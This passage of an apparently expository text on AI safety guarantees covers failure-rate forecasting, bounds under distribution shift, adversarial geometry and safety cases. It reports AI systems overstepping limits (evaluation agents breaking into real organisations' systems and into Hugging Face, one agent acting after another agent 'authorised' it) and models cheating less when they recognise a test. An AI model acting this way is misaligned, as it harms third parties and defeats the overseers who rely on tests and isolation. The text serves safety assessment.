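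The probability of one sentence also leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 answers to each query and looking for a key word anywhere in the answer. Their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were right 75 per cent of the time. They also tested system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, using multiple-choice questions that offered power-seeking and similar options. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any system prompt would give such an option had an average error of 0.05. Their forecasts of the share of system prompts that would lead the model to choose one were off by a factor of about 11 on average. Answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

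All of these tests assume that the queries seen in testing and in use come from the same source. They also extrapolate to at most 1,000 times as many queries.

### Extending a forecast to a billion queries

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the ten highest scores are −2.22, −2.36, −2.44, −2.50, −2.54, −2.58, −2.61, −2.64, −2.66 and −2.68. The highest-scoring query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the tenth about one in two million, so an ordinary test would probably find no failures.

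One query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and ten reach the lowest, so the logarithm of the share goes from −6.9 to −4.6 as the score falls by 0.46. The fitted line has a slope of about −5, with b about −18. For a billion queries, ln n is 20.7, so the forecast is

s = (20.7 − 18)/5 = 0.54, which means p = 56 per cent.

Somewhere in a billion queries, the developer should expect one that extracts the harmful answer more often than not. The table keeps the highest score fixed and changes the slope by a fifth in each direction:

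| Slope | Worst query in 100,000 | Worst query in a billion | Queries in a billion that succeed more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5.4% | 75% | 32 |
| −5 | 2.6% | 56% | 2.4 |
| −6 | 1.4% | 40% | 0.2 |

At 100,000 queries, an error of a fifth in the slope changes the forecast by about a factor of two in either direction. At a billion, the forecast ranges from 32 queries that usually succeed to probably none. An error of this size is not unusual, because even the best statistical estimate of such a slope from ten scores has a typical error of about 30 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the line stays straight for another six powers of ten.

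Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend to billions of queries, since this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The example suggests more caution, at least about counts of dangerous queries. A developer can reduce the error by testing more queries, and can check the line by forecasting from a tenth of them and comparing the result with the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead trains the agents themselves so that a forecast from a small set of tasks comes closer to the worst case on a larger set.

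### Proven lower bounds for one prompt

Nazeri and colleagues prove their bounds, but only for one prompt at a time. Like BEAVER, their program explores a tree of partial answers. When a partial answer breaks the rule, the program stops there and adds its probability to a running total, because every continuation breaks the rule too. If S is the set of harmful partial answers found so far, then

sum of P(y) for y in S ≤ P(harmful answer).

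To find harmful branches quickly, the program compares the model's internal activations with a direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. If the direction is wrong, the search may be less efficient, but the total is still a true lower bound.

In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, such as the name of an ingredient. The program and plain sampling each generated about 1,000 tokens. Some results, with the model limited to its ten most probable tokens at each step, are:

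| Model and request | Temperature | Proven lower bound | Range from sampling, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive for a bomb | 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0 to 3.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive for a bomb | 0.8 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 0.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 to 10% |
| Phi-4, explosive for authorised use | 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 26% |
| Phi-4, explosive for authorised use | 1.0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 to 26% |

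Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If people sent the second prompt a billion times, the bound guarantees an average of at least 600 answers that break the rule. For Phi-4 at a temperature of 1.0, the bound guarantees an average of one such answer only if people sent the prompt more than 40 trillion times. The search also found an odd opening token, "IAA", after which the model gave harmful answers. A developer can use such answers in further training.

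A lower bound can prove that a system breaks a limit. If the limit is one harmful answer in a billion and the lower bound is 6 × 10⁻⁷, the system fails. But a lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴ does not show that the system passes, because the true probability could be anywhere between 10⁻¹⁴ and 1. The bound may be low because the model is safe or because the search missed the harmful branches. Comparisons between lower bounds are unreliable for the same reason. Llama's bound for the bomb request was higher at a temperature of 0.8 than at 1.0, but this does not show that 0.8 is more dangerous.

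Even a proof of failure depends on the rule used to define failure. A refusal that named one of the listed ingredients as a hazard would count as harmful, so someone has to read the answers counted in the bound.

To show that a model is safe on a prompt, a program needs an upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer, so it must also add up the probabilities of harmless answers, as BEAVER does. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that the one-sided bounds of Nazeri and colleagues can never show that a model is safe.

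To prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at most one in a billion, the program would have to explore all but a billionth of the total probability. Checking every answer above some small probability isn't enough, because the less likely answers can be so numerous that together they make up most of the total. If a model's most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, its most likely 128-token answer has a probability of only about one in 700,000. At that length, proving the bound is far harder than finding one harmful answer whose probability exceeds it.

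## Allowing for attackers and for changed conditions of use

Random testing, importance sampling and forecasting all start from a distribution D of inputs, and their results apply to a system in use only if its inputs also come from D. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can bring D closer to the distribution of inputs in use, but does not cover changes over time. Their misuse forecasts also consider only attackers who do not adapt.

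The main objection to distribution-relative guarantees is that the inputs a system receives in use never quite follow the distribution the guarantee assumes, and sometimes differ greatly from it. The mildest cause is unintended drift, as when a tax chatbot gets different questions in April or a bank replaces its scanners. Users also learn which phrasings get the answer they want and pass them on, so the system's own behaviour changes what people send.

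Attackers search for a failure and then repeat it. If one prompt in a million causes a failure, an attacker who draws prompts at random from D needs about a million tries, or 12 days at one per second. Better methods are faster. An attacker who can tell how close each prompt came to failing could use the same splitting procedure that developers use to estimate rare failures.

Agents are models that act through other software, and many of their inputs depend on their own earlier actions. An agent that opens a file reads its contents next, so opening the wrong file may soon put the agent in a situation that no test included.

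### How much the failure rate can grow

Call the distribution in use Q. The simplest repair assumes that no input is more than R times as likely in use as in the test, so that Q(x) ≤ R · D(x) for every input x. Adding up over the failing inputs gives

Suppose inputs originally follow a distribution D, and changed conditions of use replace it with a distribution Q. If no input is more than R times as likely under Q as under D, the probability of failure grows by at most a factor of R, because P under Q [failure] = sum of Q(x) over failing x ≤ R · (sum of D(x) over failing x) = R · P under D [failure].

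The bound needs no information about the model or about which inputs fail.

Suppose a model has a tested failure rate of one in a million, and an attacker sends only prompts from a region that made up 1 in 100,000 of the test distribution. Each prompt in the region becomes 100,000 times as likely, so R = 100,000 and the bound on the failure rate is 10 per cent. The attacker reaches this bound if every failing prompt lies in the region. To keep this attacker to one failure in a million prompts, the developer would need a tested rate of one in 10¹¹. Showing that takes about 300 billion samples without a failure, or 82 years of traffic at 10 million queries a day.

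With the same tested rate of one in a million, other changes give:

| Change between test and use | R | Bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| A topic grows from 2 to 10 per cent of requests | 5 | 5 in a million |
| A way of asking spreads from 1 user in 10,000 to 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| An agent's surroundings make each new input up to 1.1 times as likely, over 100 steps | 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 13,800 | 1.4% |
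| An attacker keeps to 1 in 100,000 of the distribution | 100,000 | 10% |
| An attacker sends one typical prompt of 1,000 tokens, at 3 bits per token | about 10⁹⁰³ | None |

The agent's row shows how small differences multiply over a long task. The last row is vacuous, as any R above a million would be, because an attacker who can choose the prompt needs only one that fails.

Establishing R is difficult even for ordinary drift. Most long prompts occur only once, so nobody can compare how likely a given prompt was before and after the drift. A developer can count topics or languages instead, but must then assume that the mix of prompts within each one stayed the same. An attack phrased as a medical question would violate that assumption while leaving the share of medical questions almost unchanged.

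R is also infinite as soon as something new appears. The developer can set those inputs aside and add their whole share to the bound:

If D is the distribution of inputs in the test and Q is the distribution in use, then P_Q[failure] ≤ R · P_D[failure] + P_Q[x is more than R times as likely under Q as under D].

If one request in 200 concerns a product that did not exist during the test, the second term is 0.5 per cent, a thousand times the bound for the growing topic.

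### Guarantees over a set of nearby distributions

Instead of limiting the change in each input's probability, a developer can limit the overall distance between D and Q, and bound the worst failure rate over every distribution within that distance. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses the Hellinger distance h, where

h² = 1 − (sum over x of √(D(x) · Q(x))).

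It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no input in common. The method assumes little more than a limit on how bad a single error can be, so it scales to large problems. For a failure that either happens or does not, a tested rate p can grow to at most

sin²(arcsin √p + arccos(1 − h²)).

With p = 0.1 per cent and h² = 0.01, the bound is about 3 per cent. With p = 0 it is still 2 per cent, because a distribution this close to D can put 2 per cent of its probability on inputs that D never produces. More testing on inputs from D cannot lower the bound any further.

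Both R and the Hellinger distance stop being useful when every input changes slightly. For example, a new scanner may make each image one grey level darker, and then the new images may include none of the old ones. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) avoids this problem by using the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance that inputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its method transforms inputs as the model runs, and gives a guarantee for every distribution within a certified value of W of the original.

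The Wasserstein distance also makes use of proofs about neighbourhoods. Pair each tested input x with an input y from use so that the average distance between them is W. Then y can fail only if x has a failing neighbour within distance r, or if y is farther than r from x. At most a share W/r of the pairs can be that far apart, so

P under Q [failure] ≤ P under D [some neighbour within r fails] + W/r.

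*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) proves a result of this kind for predictions of where a moving system can go. Its guarantee against altered trajectories also holds for nearby distributions, with an extra term that depends on the ratio between the size of the alterations and the distance between the distributions.

Suppose a verifier has proved a digit reader robust within r = 1.58 around each of 3,000 random digits, which limits the first term to 0.1 per cent. A new scanner that changes images by 0.079 on average, less than one grey level per pixel if spread evenly, then adds 5 percentage points to the bound. This is because one image in 20 could change by the full 1.58 while the rest don't change at all. If the developer can show that no image changes that much, the extra term drops out and the bound returns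 to 0.1 per cent.

Bounds like these can't improve much without more information about the change. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) notes that, with enough data, an adversary can choose a distribution exactly as bad as its Wasserstein bounds allow. These bounds suit cameras and scanners better than chatbots, because the distance between two prompts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ, and an attacker has no reason to stay near the test distribution.

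### Failures close to almost every input

In some high-dimensional distributions, an attacker who can only change a given input slightly is nearly as strong as one who can send any input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a task simple enough to analyse. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere the point is on.

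In "Adversarial Spheres", a small ReLU network trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart made no errors on 20 million new points. A search restricted to the spheres still found errors, all of them valid inputs that the test could have drawn. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error the search found was 0.18 away on average. The closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

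The explanation is a property called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Almost every point therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction one chooses as north. Now place all the errors in a cap around the north pole. A theorem from geometry says that this arrangement keeps them as far from the other points, on average, as possible. If the errors make up a share μ of the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

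d = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of one in a million this number is 4.75, so d is 0.21, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. To double d, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 10²¹.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and those with measurable error rates came close to this limit. One design could represent the exact solution, and it learned that solution when given unlimited training data. When it was trained on a million points, a search could find errors, although its estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻¹¹ (the paper gives both). No sampling test could distinguish either rate from zero.

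The formula assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere, that the total size of the attacker's change is limited, and that the network makes some errors. Real images are not spread evenly. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1 per cent of the images and was 6.59 away from a typical digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors only 1.3 away, so it was much more fragile than it had to be, given the geometry of the data.

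A stronger theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, covers even classifiers that make no errors. Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, test whether it applies to real images. Suppose the images of one class have a probability density of at most U over the cube of all possible images, and the classifier assigns less than half the cube to that class. Then a random image of the class is misclassified, or has a differently labelled image within distance ε, with probability at least

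1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For a class spread evenly over the cube, U = 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3 per cent. Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube real classes fill by drawing a box around the images of each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box filled about one part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube, so U is at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷. The theorem's lower bound on the probability is then negative, and so uninformative, unless the attacker may change every colour value by about half its full range.

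The box estimate of U may be too high. It required at least 30,000 images per class, made by rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals, and these copies probably fill less space than 30,000 separate photographs would. But U would have to be smaller by hundreds of powers of ten for the theorem to imply anything about small changes.

Goradel and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained at different resolutions, and found that the average squared change per pixel needed to fool them fell as resolution rose. For one classifier trained to resist attacks, it was 30 times lower at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, however, so although the attacks became harder to see, their total size, as measured in the sphere formula, rose by about 13 per cent. Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or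 the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, concludes that the sphere result probably does not by itself explain the attacks seen in practice.

The sphere result still matters for certificates because it shows that a model's failure rate can be too small to measure even when almost every input has a failure close to it. An assessor who has to allow for small malicious changes needs proofs about the neighbourhoods of inputs, or a bound that holds for every prompt.

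### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails in 1 per cent of conversations that it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real conversations for tests, its failure rate is 0.1 per cent in testing and 0.9 per cent in use. If it recognises 99.9 per cent of tests instead, its failure rate in testing falls to 0.001 per cent, and the rate in use is 900 times as high. Running more of the same tests would estimate the testing rate more precisely but would not narrow this gap.

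Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use to 12 models, and asking each model up to five questions about which kind it was reading. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

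Part of the score may come from the choice of transcripts. About 24 per cent of the test transcripts were agent sessions, compared with 44 per cent of the real ones, so a model that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would score 0.60 from that difference alone. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also found that which model wrote a transcript affected the judgement, and they partly corrected for this.

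They measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that whether a model acts on this recognition is a separate question. It cites work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests, and a finding that a model's stated suspicion of being tested has limited effect on its behaviour.

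Newer models may be different. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, chosen because the line had made the most difference there in earlier tests, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method, after cheating on almost none of a set of traps. A low rate of cheating on recognisable traps may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary work.

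Anthropic reports a related measurement for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from safety audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), it had in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how or by how much the behaviour changed, so a reader can't correct the test results for it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

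Developers can try to make tests harder for a model to recognise, or suppress its internal signal that it is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. Experiments that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite show that such interventions shift safety-relevant behaviour. Suppressing the signal requires access to the model's internals, which outside assessors often lack.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

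A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, of 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed in July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six. The prompt had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that supplied the test environments.

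The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

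Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would show no incident 88 per cent of the time. The rate depends on how many of the runs took place in environments with an open connection, and in how many of those the model had a reason to use it, so it is not a fixed property of the models.

Two assumptions failed in the incident at OpenAI, also in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had meant to isolate the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Redwood Research, which investigated with the evaluation organisation METR, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the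 attack.

Communication between agents undermines the statistics as well as the security. The binomial bound requires independent samples, but here one agent's discovery became another's input. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated over whether an action was authorised, then went ahead after another agent gave it permission, though some agents refused to take part. Thousands of runs that share messages may provide little more evidence about a new situation than a few independent ones.

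The mix of tasks mattered too. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. A test built only from tasks with known solutions would probably have missed most of this behaviour, yet users also give agents tasks that can't be done.

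Before the attack, OpenAI had evidence that the isolation was failing. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and the evaluations resumed.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks. The rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service, which the evaluations had not used. For this behaviour, a developer who measured one failure in 100,000 runs with the public set-up could see more than one in 1,000 if the same model ran without it.

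## Using a limited guarantee in a safety case

A failure rate can change a hundredfold with the system prompt, so it means little unless we know which system was measured, who uses it and what counts as harm. In a safety case, the developer states these facts alongside the failure rate and uses them to draw a conclusion about the system's safety.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case is a tree with one claim at the top. The paper's example comes from a template by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and its top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The template's argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. The top claim is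 split into two: the model would not give attackers useful help with conventional attacks, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

Each step down the tree divides a claim into parts, replaces it with one that is easier to check, or supports it with evidence. A side-claim states the assumption that makes the step valid. In a hypothetical extension of the template, Barrett and colleagues suppose that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They argue that the damage would stay below $1 billion, because no past attack of a new kind cost that much in its first seven days. The side-claim is that attacks made with AI will resemble past ones. Every failure rate estimated from a sample of inputs needs a similar side-claim, that future inputs will resemble the tested ones.

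Assurance 2.0 calls a doubt about any part of the tree a defeater. Suppose a developer claims that an assistant fails on fewer than one query in 1,000, because 3,000 sampled answers contained no failure. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as logs with a higher failure rate. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a finding that the judge missed half of the failures. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if users now ask different questions, even a flawless test does not support the claim. The developer answers as many defeaters as possible, and someone then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

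The method also asks how much each piece of evidence changes the probability of a claim C. One measure of the weight of evidence E is

P(C given E) − P(C).

A vacuous guarantee adds no weight to a safety case. If a proof applies only above a confidence that no real digit reaches, it gives no additional reason to trust the network on real digits. Repeating a test on the same 50 email requests also adds little weight. A clean result on prompts from a different source adds more, because that result would be surprising if the claim were false.

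### How doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to explain the difference between a failure rate and the confidence in it. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun, and past records show that such predictions are right 19 times in 20. The 95 per cent describes the reliability of the forecasting, not the weather. Similarly, a developer can make a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker claim with high confidence.

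Overall confidence in a safety case falls as its argument grows. Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment with seven components needs 99.3 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall. If the components are independent, their confidences multiply, and 0.993⁷ is 0.952. A more cautious method adds the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7 per cent total 4.9 per cent. If each component had 95 per cent confidence, the usual level in sampling, overall confidence would be 70 per cent by the first method and 65 per cent by the second. Independent lines of evidence for the same claim could raise it.

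Few components of an AI safety case are likely to reach 99.3 per cent, since many depend on judgements about future events. Barrett and colleagues tried estimating such probabilities with several language models instead of a panel of experts. This makes the estimates repeatable, but they can all share the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values and use them to compare arguments.

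### The objection from safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. British nuclear regulation introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in many industries now develop them from the start of a design until the system goes out of service. AI researchers mostly write theirs after training, to justify a release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests at the end are only one part of the argument for its safety. The paper also criticises the institute's template for attaching evidence directly to the claim about new attacks, with no argument to connect them.

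In the practice they recommend, the developer lists the hazards, removes those it can, reduces the likelihood or severity of the others, and records what is left as residual risk. A named person or body, the risk owner, decides whether to accept that risk. In Britain the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

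This order of work favours some of the guarantees described earlier over others. Restricting a triage service to four codes removes the hazard of harmful free text, and rejecting unfamiliar inputs reduces a hazard. A sampled failure rate only measures the risk that remains, and a developer who starts with sampling may never ask whether the service needed free text.

### What developers now require

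In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a safety case. Someone who did not write the case looks for defeaters, or holes in its argument, and writes a dissent to which the training team must reply. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must start its plan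 for pausing every affected run.

These guidelines partly answer the objection by Feakins and colleagues, because they apply before and during training. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. OpenAI had already restarted frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

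The safeguards are dataset reviews, isolation, monitoring and red-teaming, in which people or models try to break the system. None is a proof. In the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the list but worries about the habit of enumerating risks, and doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of residual risks leaves out any that nobody thought of.

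Outsiders have begun to check some of the claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. thezvi objects that the assessors will have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised.

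### A medical chatbot from end to end

Suppose a health service wants a chatbot to answer adults' questions about common medicines. The figures below are invented, but the calculation would be the same with real ones. The chatbot receives 10,000 questions a day, or 3.65 million a year. An answer counts as harmful if a pharmacist judges that following it could injure the patient. The claim is that at most 500 harmful answers a year reach patients.

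The developer first has to decide what the system includes, which *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) calls drawing the system boundary. If the boundary is too small, the case misses risks that the developer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the developer has to answer for things beyond its control. Here the system includes the model, a monitor that can block answers, and the software around them, but not what patients do with the answers.

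The developer has four pieces of evidence:

- An output bound limits each of 100 listed dangerous answers to a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, whatever the prompt.
- Pharmacists checked 3,000 randomly chosen answers to questions in the tested domain and found none harmful, so the failure rate there is at most 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.
- Logs show that 2 per cent of questions fall outside the tested domain, for example because they concern children or rare medicines.
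- The monitor blocks 90 per cent of harmful answers before the patient reads them.

Let N be the number of questions, K the number of listed answers and ε the bound on each. Let o be the share of questions outside the tested domain, u and q the limits on the failure rate inside and outside it, and m the share of harmful answers that the monitor blocks. Then

harmful answers a year ≤ N · [Kε + (1 − o)·u·(1 − m) + o·q·(1 − m)].

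Nobody has tested the questions outside the domain, so the only safe value for q is 1. The first row of the table gives the result, and each of the others changes one thing:

| Change | Listed answers | Questions inside the domain | Questions outside the domain | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 358 | 7,300 | 7,658 |
| Output bound 1,000 times tighter | under 0.001 | 358 | 7,300 | 7,658 |
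| 30,000 clean samples instead of 3,000 | 0.04 | 36 | 7,300 | 7,336 |
| Refuse 95% of questions outside the domain | 0.04 | 358 | 365 | 723 |
| Test 300 questions from outside the domain and find no harmful answer | 0.04 | 358 | 73 | 431 |

The untested 2 per cent of questions account for 95 per cent of the total. Checking another 27,000 answers to ordinary questions reduces the total by 4 per cent, while checking 300 answers to unusual questions reduces it by 94 per cent. Barrett and colleagues recommend ranking doubts by their effect on confidence and by the effort needed to resolve them, which puts checking the 300 answers first.

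The total is an upper limit, not a forecast. If the chatbot actually fails on 5 per cent of the unusual questions, it gives 365 harmful answers to them a year, not 7,300. Testing lowers the limit but makes answers safer only if the developer finds and fixes failures. Refusing unusual questions prevents harm, but it sends about 190 patients a day to a pharmacist, plus any whom the filter turns away by mistake.

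The output bound is much tighter than ordinary use requires. Loosening it a hundredfold would add fewer than four harmful answers a year, and the chatbot would wrongly refuse fewer good ones. The bound is more valuable against attackers. A script that sends 1,000 hostile prompts a day adds 365,000 untested questions a year and raises the limit on harmful answers by 36,500, but the bound on the listed answers still holds for all of these prompts. Long notes that safety assurance usually concerns intended use, so the safety case has to state whether such prompts count. A cap on questions per user may reduce the risk from them more than any proof.

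The last row meets the target of 500 only if the monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful answers. If the developer estimated that rate from a test in which the monitor blocked 180 of 200 harmful answers, the true miss rate could be 14 per cent, which would raise the total to about 600. The monitor may also do worse on unusual questions, since its developers probably tested it on ordinary ones. If it catches only half of the harmful answers to unusual questions, the total rises to 723. We can be only 90 per cent confident that both sampled limits hold, because each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

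A risk owner at the health service now has to decide whether to accept a limit of 600. The developer could check more answers, set the monitor to block more, or drop the most dangerous medicines from the service. If none of these is reasonably practicable, the owner may accept the limit and record why. The owner should also agree in advance on what would reopen the decision. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent means about ten harmful answers a day inside the domain, of which the monitor should block nine. If staff confirm 20 harmful answers a day for a week, the claim about the failure rate is false, however good the original test was.

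### Matching guarantees to claims

Each kind of guarantee leaves a different assumption for the rest of the case to support, and the operator can look for signs that the assumption has broken down:

| Guarantee | Claim it can support | Assumption to argue separately | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over the whole domain that answers are stable | No small change to any input switches a confident answer to another | Confident answers are correct, and enough real inputs get one | Confident mistakes, or few inputs above the threshold |
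| Proof over a described set of inputs | The property holds for every input in the set | The set contains what arrives in use, or software refuses the rest | More inputs fall outside the set |
| Bound on each listed answer, for every prompt | No prompt makes a listed answer likely | The list includes the harmful answers in all their wordings | A harmful answer in a new wording |
| Fixed output format or limit on tools | The system never produces or does anything beyond the limit | Everything within the limit is harmless, even when repeated | Harm from permitted outputs or actions |
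| Failure rate from random samples | Failures are rarer than the limit on inputs from the tested source | Use resembles the test, reviewers recognise failures, and the model behaves the same when tested | Confirmed failures above the limit, or a new mix of topics |
| Estimate or forecast of rare failures | A rough size for the risk, to decide what to test next | The method finds the relevant failures, or the trend continues | Failures arrive earlier than forecast |
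| Bound under changed conditions | The failure rate grows by at most a stated factor | No input becomes more common by more than that factor | A topic or phrasing grows faster, or a new one appears |

In practice, a safety case combines several rows of the table. The chatbot's case needs both the output bound and the sample, because the bound doesn't cover wrong doses and the sample doesn't cover hostile prompts.

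### The dispute over proof

Some researchers want safety cases to rely far more on proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. They argue that tests can't give enough assurance about highly capable systems, which will meet situations that nobody tested. The proof doesn't have to cover the whole network, because a separate program can check each proposed action before it takes effect.

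Sceptics doubt the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that a proof about the physical world is really a proof about a symbolic approximation of it. Such a proof would also need accurate data about the state of the world when the system acts. To prove that a dose will not harm a patient, the chatbot's developer would need a model of the patient's body and a list of every other medicine the patient takes, including any the patient may have forgotten to mention. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist at Anthropic, has also doubted that formal methods can deliver such guarantees for advanced AI, though he values them for ordinary software. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, since engineers have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for simpler software.

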